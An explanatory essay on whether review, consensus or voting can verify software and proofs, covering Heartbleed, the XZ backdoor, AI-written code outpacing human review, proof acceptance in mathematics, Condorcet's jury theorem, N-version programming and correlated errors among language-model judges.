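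The overlap between two readers' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose Anna finds 10 flaws and Ben finds 8, including 4 that Anna also found. Ben has found 4 of Anna's 10, which suggests that he notices about 40 per cent of all the flaws. If his 8 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, the program has about 20. Anna and Ben have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain.

This estimate also requires independent readers. If all 8 of Ben's flaws were among Anna's 10, the same calculation would give a total of 10, with none left to find. That could be right, but the result could be the same if both of them could see only the easy flaws. Close agreement between reviewers is therefore poor evidence that a program is free of flaws, unless we know that they tend to notice different things.

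### Do many eyes find every bug?

*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) quotes the slogan "many eyes make all bugs shallow", which Eric Raymond named Linus's Law after the creator of Linux. A bug is "shallow" if somebody finds it easy to solve. The slogan suggests that flaws in open-source software should soon come to light, because anyone can read the code. In Raymond's original essay, users do much of the work by reporting problems they run into. This works well for a program that crashes when it opens a large file, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody attacks it, so users have nothing to report.

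Reviewers do catch some of these flaws before release. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) covers 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects and reports 413 changes that contained a security vulnerability, about one in 650. This count excludes flaws that nobody noticed, and projects that require several people to approve every change still release software with security flaws.

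The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. One computer could send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still working. The request included the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive the byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. Another developer had reviewed the faulty code before the project accepted it. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and two groups of researchers independently found the flaw about two years later.

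The missing check would have taken a line or two of code, and many programmers could have spotted the omission. But although anyone was free to read the code, OpenSSL had very few regular developers and little money, and most of the companies that relied on it assumed that someone else was examining it.

The Heartbleed reviewer made an honest mistake, but a maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, deliberately added a backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021 and became a co-maintainer after other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with the backdoor, which could give the attacker control of certain machines through their remote login service.

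Reading the public source code in the usual way would not have revealed the backdoor. The attacker had disguised the harmful code as test data, and the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, not in the shared code that volunteers normally read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the stable versions that most servers run. Dykstra recalls that Ken Thompson had shown forty years earlier that an attacker can plant unexpected behaviour in the parts of a system that reviewers do not inspect.

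Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the code was open, but his discovery began with a measurement and depended on a good deal of luck.

In 2026 Anthropic and other AI developers reported that their models had found serious flaws in well-known open-source projects, some of them decades old. These reports come from companies with models to sell, but a maintainer can often confirm a flaw by making the program fail, even if the flaw was difficult to find, so the claims are easier to check than most claims about AI. Such old flaws contradict the "all" in Raymond's law. They also suggest that many bugs survived because nobody had searched patiently enough in the right place, and a machine can easily keep searching. Attackers can use the same models, so maintainers have less time to repair a flaw once such a search becomes possible.

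### Rewarding people who break things

Cryptographers have a stronger tradition of hostile review. They publish a proposed encryption method in full, and other cryptographers try to break it. Publishing a successful attack can make someone well known, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code gains little by finding a fault and may annoy a colleague.

SIKE, a method of agreeing on secret keys, was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It developed from a scheme published in 2011, and in 2017 it entered a public competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven announced an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

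Their attack exploited extra information that each party had to publish for the method to work. Cryptographers had long suspected that this information might be dangerous, but had found attacks only on variants of the scheme. Castryck and Decru succeeded by using a geometry theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed. Few people knew both Kani's work and the details of the encryption method, so another decade of review by people with the same training might have done very little to expose this flaw.

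SIKE can also count as a success for public review, because the attack came while NIST was still considering whether to make it a standard. But eleven years without a break had given people too much confidence in it. A method's age is weak evidence of its security unless we also know how many able people have tried to break it and what they tried.

Software companies create a similar incentive when they pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. According to the dissertation on security reviewers, such programmes for the browsers Chrome and Firefox were both good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome's programme uncovered more flaws than Firefox's for almost the same total cost, so how a company designs its rewards may matter as much as the amount it spends.

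### When AI writes the code

AI tools have made code much faster to write, but people have not become correspondingly faster at reading it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The developers had AI tools with no spending limit.

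| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025, but AI tools may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.46. They regard this as an upper bound for the industry because the company offered unusually good conditions.

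The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the shares in the table, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group were doing more work than before but falling further behind.

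Fagan's procedure would be out of the question at this pace. A developer who submits 44 changes of 61 lines each produces about 2,700 lines a month. At Fagan's rates for preparation and meetings, four people would need about 160 working hours between them to inspect those lines, which is roughly a month's work for one person. Before the change, the same calculation gives about 43 hours. (Both figures are rough, because a few very large changes can make the real total much higher than the median suggests.)

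He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures are sensible, but they would not reveal a flaw like Heartbleed, which stayed hidden for two years. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

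AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval and received about 9 per cent more human comments, after adjustment for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds. Both results suggest that people who do read AI-written code have at least as much work as before.

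In open-source projects, many AI-written changes get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Although they know the code less well, contributors with little responsibility for a project had such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did.

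*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, on average across 224 organisations that publish AI research software, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For AI-written changes, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for much of it. Among the contributors who automated most heavily, the share fell from about 50 per cent before coding agents came into use to below 30 per cent. Because this group's share was already low, AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and everyone else.

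A recorded human review may mean less than it used to. Duma and colleagues found that people who took part in reviews of AI-written changes were often instructing an agent, such as telling it what to change next, rather than assessing the code independently. A project's records may therefore show that a person was involved in a change that nobody has read closely.

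## How do mathematicians come to accept a proof?

Mathematicians accept a proof once enough people capable of finding a mistake in it have looked for one and found none. They rarely write the proof out in a formal language. The checking takes longer than a code review, but it works well enough for mathematicians to build on results that are centuries old. In 1979 three computer scientists described this process in detail to argue that proofs about programs could never go through a similar one.

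### A message to other mathematicians

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis noted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that Bertrand Russell had shown how to reduce ordinary proofs to chains of formal steps, but needed three enormous volumes to get a little way into arithmetic. Almost no theorem had a formal proof, so mathematicians must have had another reason to believe their theorems.

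On their account, a proof begins as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard and thinks again if the colleague is unconvinced. If the proof holds up, a draft circulates, referees read it, and a journal publishes it for a wider audience. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, and some find new proofs or a more general theorem. Others use the result in their own work, and a contradiction there would show that something was wrong.

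DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's best example is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in the 1960s to show that the usual axioms of set theory leave certain questions open. In the 1977 conference version of their paper, they reported that very few logicians believed his proofs at first. Others then reformulated the idea in algebraic terms, connected it with more familiar parts of logic and generalised it. By 1976 graduate students were learning it routinely, and half the papers in a random sample from a leading logic journal depended on it.

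The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that his colleagues published 200,000 theorems a year. Other mathematicians ignored most of these. The theorems they do take up tend to be easy to state and interesting to think about.

De Millo and colleagues also described a case in which this process at first failed to settle which result was right. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had calculated the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes the ways of wrapping a sphere around a shape. Their answers contradicted each other, so at least one proof was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither found an error in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American answer, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider the problem. According to the 1977 version, one of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics.

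The three authors concluded that a proof does little by itself to make a theorem credible. But the story also supports checking proofs by machine. Both groups were competent and highly motivated, yet they failed to find the error because the proofs consisted largely of long symbolic and numerical calculations, which computers check far better than people do. The third proof made the American answer more likely but did not show where the Japanese had gone wrong.

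### Why nobody would read a program proof

De Millo and colleagues expected proofs of programs to fail at the first stage. Even a small program could need dozens of pages of formal proof, containing no idea that anyone would want to tell a friend about. If nobody read the proof, nobody would restate it, generalise it or find its mistakes, so people could accept it only on faith.

They thought that changes to a program made the problem worse, because altering one line can ruin a program and they saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a version that differed by a single line. They also did not accept that proofs of small algorithms would add up to proofs of large systems, because much of a real system consists of error messages, special cases and repairs. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, had more than 3,000 rates of pay.

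In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that an automatic verifier would not help. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He would still not know how the program behaves outside the limits assumed in the specification. They added that the message for a large program would in fact always be "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program contains mistakes.

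De Millo and colleagues feared that belief in proofs could even make systems more fragile. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this confidence to that of the *Titanic*'s builders.

They also objected that a proof is worth something only if the specification and the program have independent origins, whereas in practice programmers change each in the light of the other. If a sorting program's proof fails because the program loses repeated values, somebody could make the proof succeed by deleting the requirement about repeated values from the specification. The customer would still have a program that loses them. This is a good reason to watch how a specification changes, but it doesn't make the proof worthless, because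 a specification and a program can disagree even if the people who wrote them knew both.

### The letters of 1979

Six months later, *Communications of the ACM* published eleven letters about the paper under the title "Comments on Social Processes and Proofs". Most praised the paper, and one reader called it the first article he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973. Two writers, Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, defended verification.

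Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on a few diagrams. He thought a program without a demonstration that it works was like a conjecture. He did not believe that the correctness of a theorem should be decided "by a general election". The association published programs under a two-page policy that covered indentation and comments but did not require authors to show that their programs were correct. Lamport asked only that programmers convince their readers, as mathematicians have to.

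Maurer answered the paper almost point by point. He wrote that programmers trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce, and that programmers could learn to trust a verifier in the same way. He also argued that changing part of a program need not invalidate all of its proofs. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and when a programmer rewrites one subroutine so that it still meets its old precondition and postcondition, the other proofs remain valid.

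He also told a story about excitement, in which a colleague could not work out why an eleven-line sorting program always stopped. The program compares two neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves one place forward. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Its position i therefore moves back and forth. To prove that the program stops, they needed a variant, like the shrinking remainder in the division program.

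Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he thought of counting all the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, wherever they are in the list, instead of only neighbouring pairs. He rushed back to tell his colleague. If U is the number of such pairs, the variant is 2U − i + 99:

| What the program does in one pass | Change in U | Change in i | Change in 2U − i + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pair alone and moves forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
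| Swaps the first pair and moves forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swaps a later pair and moves back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The quantity falls on every pass through the loop. It can't go below 0, because U is at least 0 and i is at most 99 while the loop is running. So the program must stop.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that this example supported their case. Maurer had enjoyed thinking about the program because it was short and interesting, and they doubted he would enjoy thinking about a report generator deep inside accounting software. They also wrote that there was no objective evidence that verification worked better than ordinary testing, only testimonials from its supporters.

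### Which predictions came true

*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) revisits the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. By 2009 researchers had verified compilers and parts of operating systems, so the 1979 prediction that a verifier's message would always be "NOT VERIFIED" had failed. Asperti and colleagues quote Lamport's later remark that the 1979 paper compared a reasonable kind of engineering that ignores verification with an unrealistic idea of verification held only by its most naive supporters.

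De Millo and colleagues also objected that formal proofs are too long, citing an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis. Asperti and colleagues replied that a formal proof can use any theorem already proved formally, just as a program can call a library. Maurer had made the same point in 1979, and expected a formal proof to be ten or perhaps a hundred times as long as the informal one. Asperti and colleagues added that large programs are also very long texts in strictly formal languages. Most of these programs work most of the time, so people evidently can manage formal texts of that length.

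The tests of CompCert with random programs now provide the evidence that the three authors found missing in 1979, at least for compilers.

The paper's central mistake was to assume that people can trust a formal proof only by reading it. Users of a proof assistant trust its kernel instead. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, the paper was right that proofs need a social process, but tools like Isabelle can confine this process to a small logical core. The column omits the specification, which people also have to judge.

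"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was also wrong that no community could develop around formal verification. It allowed that someone might read another person's verification to borrow from it, but held that there would be nothing to borrow. Users of Lean and Isabelle now share large libraries of formal proofs and constantly reuse one another's lemmas.

The paper was more accurate about cost. Keeping proofs up to date has been expensive, as the seL4 team found, and most software still has no proofs. The column quotes Hoare's 1995 admission that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research had set out to solve. Richard Hill, who supported the paper in 1979, had already suggested why. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which urgent repairs and routine debugging took up only 17 per cent of maintenance time, while improvements requested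 by users, which a proof would not have identified, took 40 per cent.

People are still discussing the paper. Paulson returned to it in March 2025 in *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*, two weeks before he published his reply to Fetzer. By then Lipton, who co-wrote the paper, had mixed feelings about it. An editor had wanted to reprint it, but a colleague thought it too polemical to include, and Lipton took the title of *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) from that colleague. In that piece, he put less weight than before on the impossibility of verification and more on the purpose of proofs, which is to explain why a theorem is true and to help people prove other things.

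Asperti and colleagues describe a proof as both a certificate that a statement is true and an explanation of why, two purposes that a proof assistant separates. They suggest leaving the certificate to the computer and the explanation to people. They also warn that a certificate is not enough to justify publication, because a correct theorem may interest no one.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

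In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal mistake.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He planned to set this country aside, colour the rest of the map with four colours and then put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he had to recolour part of the map to free one.

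Suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by crossing only red and green countries form a *chain*. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, we can swap red and green throughout it. The red neighbour becomes green, and the missing country can be red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts from the blue neighbour without changing the yellow neighbour. The blue neighbour becomes yellow, and the missing country can be blue.

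This part of the proof is correct. When a country has five neighbours, however, two of them share a colour, and freeing that colour may take two swaps. Kempe showed that each swap would be safe on its own, but the first can recolour countries in the chain that makes the second safe. Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens.

Kempe's argument was short, and his readers had plenty of time to check it. According to the 1977 version of the paper, well-known mathematicians later rediscovered the same proof and convinced their colleagues, so the mistake was evidently hard to see.

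Using the theorem could not have exposed the mistake either, because the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, and Georges Gonthier later completed a formal proof. Nobody could have found a map that needed five colours or derived a contradiction from the claim that four are enough, so only someone who studied Kempe's argument closely could discover the mistake. De Millo and colleagues were right that successful use makes a theorem more believable, but it gives much less support to any particular proof.

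### Two proofs about packing spheres

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, with about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, appointed a panel of referees. Asperti and colleagues report that after three years the referees believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, because it had too many low-level parts with no general idea behind them and relied heavily on computation. The journal published a shortened version in 2005 and put the unreviewed code on its website.

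These referees were experts with far more time than most referees get, and the problem was famous enough to give them a strong reason to look. They ran out of energy because there was too much to check. Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a formal proof that he and more than twenty collaborators completed in 2014. They found mistakes in the original proof, all of which they could repair. A computer had now checked the steps that exhausted the referees, but it could not check whether the theorem was stated correctly. Scharf pointed out the misplaced constant three years later.

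Maryna Viazovska's 2016 solution of the corresponding problem in eight dimensions had a very different reception. Lipton quotes the mathematician Henry Cohn, who recalled that several people understood her proof within days. Within a week, Cohn, Viazovska and three others had adapted her method to 24 dimensions.

Adapting a proof to new problems gives mathematicians a better reason for confidence in it than a referee's approval does. They have to know what each step does and whether it still works under the new conditions, so they are likely to notice a gap. Merely citing a theorem tests only its conclusion. Kempe's readers might have found the mistake in his proof of the four colour theorem sooner if they had tried to turn his recolouring method into a procedure and run it on complicated maps.

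### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums of whole numbers. Take two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and let c be their sum. Let r be the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, however, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture is that c can seldom exceed r by much or, more precisely, that for any fixed ε greater than 0, only finitely many such sums have c > r^(1 + ε).

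In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in total, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture. They relied on a theory that he had developed largely alone, and few people outside his circle could follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two experts in closely related fields, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with him. They concluded that one essential step did not follow and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating certain objects as identical when he keeps them separate.

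A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. He was its chief editor, though he did not take part in the decision. Publication did not persuade Scholze or many other number theorists, and the theory has not led to the kind of rapid further work that followed Viazovska's proof.

This dispute has lasted longer than Kempe's proof stood, even though the critics named the step they rejected. Heawood had a map on which anyone could follow Kempe's instructions and see them fail. Scholze and Stix had no such example, and their objection depends on how one should read the theory, which the two sides dispute.

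Lipton doubted in 2019 that a formal proof would end the argument over Mochizuki's theory, but thought that a proof that explained more or solved other problems might. In 2025 Mochizuki himself supported formalising the theory in Lean, but by the end of that year nobody had published a complete formal proof.

A successful formalisation would probably settle more than Lipton suggests. The conjecture needs only a few familiar definitions, so number theorists could check the formal statement in minutes. If several kernels then accepted the proof, it would not matter whether anyone found Mochizuki's theory convincing. A failed attempt would settle much less, because his supporters could say that the people who formalised the theory had misunderstood it. But somebody would have to state exactly which objects are identical and which are not, and that might show both sides where they disagree.

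### When acceptance is good evidence

How carefully people have checked a proof matters more than how many people believe it. Suppose one proof in ten of a certain kind contains a fatal mistake. If three people study such a proof carefully, each with an even chance of noticing a mistake, and none finds one, the probability of a mistake falls from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If thirty people skim it, each with a 1 per cent chance of noticing a mistake, and none finds one, the probability falls only to about 7.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the readers work independently.

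Mathematicians need a reason to check a proof as well as the ability, because careful reading takes months and earns little credit. They make the effort when they want to use the method, when they have a rival result, or when the claim is famous. *Time* magazine reported Hans Rademacher's supposed solution of the Riemann Hypothesis in 1945, but it turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians' judgment is therefore most reliable for the results they care about most. An unremarkable theorem in a specialist journal may have had no careful reader except its referee, so a mistake in it can survive for decades.

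A proof becomes more trustworthy with time only if people examine it. Kempe's proof stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw, whereas Viazovska's readers learned a great deal in a week because they were trying to use her proof. When a critic can show others a mistake, mathematicians usually reach agreement quickly, and the author is often among the first to concede. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood presented their first joint paper to the London Mathematical Society in 1911 but never published it, because they had found that their proof was wrong.

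## Can a vote or general agreement verify a system?

A vote cannot verify a system, but it can be useful evidence if the voters have examined the system and tend to make different mistakes. Lamport did not want a general election to decide whether a theorem is correct. But there is a mathematical argument that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

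In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest jury theorem. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

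Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single voter. Larger groups do much better, as long as the voters are better than chance:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
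|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows what happens when a question misleads most people. Adding voters then makes the group more likely to be wrong.

Copying also makes a majority much less reliable. Suppose that half the time the 101 voters judge independently, and half the time they all copy one source that is right with probability 0.6. The majority is then right 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 60 = 79 per cent of the time. Even a million voters would not get above 80 per cent, because half the time they would all be repeating a single opinion.

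Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions, that voters are independent and that each does better than chance, are hard to satisfy together. If everyone who votes on a program first reads the same security report, each voter will probably judge better, but they will all share the report's mistakes. Voters who share no information may be independent, but they may also do no better than chance.

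Even without copying, a vote can approve software that some reviewers know is faulty. If 101 people read a program independently, and each has a 6 per cent chance of noticing a hard flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 99.8 per cent. But if everyone who notices nothing votes to approve, the program will pass by about 95 votes to 6. A reviewer who finds a flaw can show it to the others, but in a vote the discovery counts as only one opinion among many.

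### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have tried to apply Condorcet's idea to software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a million.

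In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

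Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosines of 0° and 1° are 1 and 0.99985, so a program that compares numbers to limited precision can easily treat different angles as equal.

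About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that testing tends to remove the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the common ones. The common faults they examined all affected programs from both universities, so a shared background at one university did not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes.

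The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some of its supporters still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

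Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests, even when different agents had written them in different languages.

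The most common mistake was again geometrical. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0). But many of the agents wrote programs that calculate the circle passing through all three points, which has a radius of 13 because the triangle is so flat. These programs wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

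Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, but no group of three failed more than 419. In each of the three languages, there were also exactly 419 tests that two or more programs failed. Voting seems to have removed most of the individual mistakes and left the shared ones.

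Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testing one copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

Comparing two programs can still be useful if engineers treat a disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson mention that the control system for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 disconnects when its two programs disagree, because the aircraft can continue safely without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system needs a majority to decide which program is right, but they cannot detect an error when both programs make the same mistake.

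### Juries of language models

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models, and some use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel adds. The calculation is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes. If ρ is 1, they always err together and count as one.

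Kohli's nine models came from seven model families. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

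The majority vote of a panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 questions. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent, even after allowing for some questions being harder than others. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on another set of questions a different model scored 84.2 per cent against the panel's 77.7. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

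When all nine models on the panel gave the same answer, it was still right 90.9 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the models' errors may be cases where people reasonably disagree.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices would match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

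*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that voting also added very little accuracy with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent if their errors had been independent. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

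Independent voters are of limited use if they are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues also tried adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones. This doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weak models made different mistakes. But the larger panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three strongest models alone.

Asking one model the same question several times and taking a vote adds little accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model was right 46.3 per cent of the time when asked once and 48.2 per cent when its answer was chosen by a vote among five attempts. Using several different models may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the middle score of several models were not significantly better than the best single judge on any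 of seven sets of tasks.

To pick the best single judge, a developer has to know which one it is. When there are no reliable answers to compare the judges with, a panel at least protects against choosing a bad one. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Someone has to check those examples by another method.

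### A unanimous vote for a faulty program

Compound is a cryptocurrency lending service that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Its users vote on changes to the program, with one vote for each COMP token they hold or have been delegated. Proposal 62, in September 2021, changed how the program paid out COMP as a reward to lenders and borrowers. It passed by 729,781 votes to 0, according to Compound (2021). As soon as the new code took effect, some people could claim far more COMP than they were owed.

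CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss* traces the mistake to a ">" that should have been "≥" in two places. The program calculated a user's reward from the difference between two counters, one for the market and one for the user. The market's counter started at 10³⁶ and the user's at 0, so the program had to raise the user's counter to 10³⁶ before subtracting. But it did so only if the market's counter was greater than 10³⁶. In markets where the counter was still exactly 10³⁶, the program skipped this step and calculated an enormous reward.

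The faulty division program contained the same kind of error, r > y in place of r ≥ y, and a failed step in the proof showed where it was. Trying to prove Compound's new code correct could also have revealed its error, if someone had specified that a user earns nothing from a market that has paid no rewards.

Voters were sent Loewen's *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*. It explained clearly why lenders and borrowers needed separate reward rates, listed three older bugs that the change would fix, and thanked the people who helped review it. It also said that the code had run on a test network for nearly a month and that "everything is working as expected". A voter who read it carefully would have understood the purpose of the change but could not have found the bug, which was only in the code.

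The voting record shows how many tokens supported the proposal, but not how many voters had read the code. Most had little reason to read it, because doing so properly takes an expert hours and a small holder's vote almost never changes the result. Voters who trusted the named reviewers were in effect copying a few people's judgement, as in the example of the 101 voters. The number 729,781 counts tokens, and one person can hold thousands of them.

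Repairing the program required two more proposals:

| Proposal | For | Against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62: change the reward rules | 729,781 | 0 | Introduced the bug |
| 63: suspend rewards for the time being | 1,045,810 | 162,221 | Its author withdrew it after the vote |
| 64: repair the reward rules | 1,037,107 | 0 | Fixed the bug |

The voters unanimously approved both the faulty code and its repair, so nobody could tell from the result which was sound.

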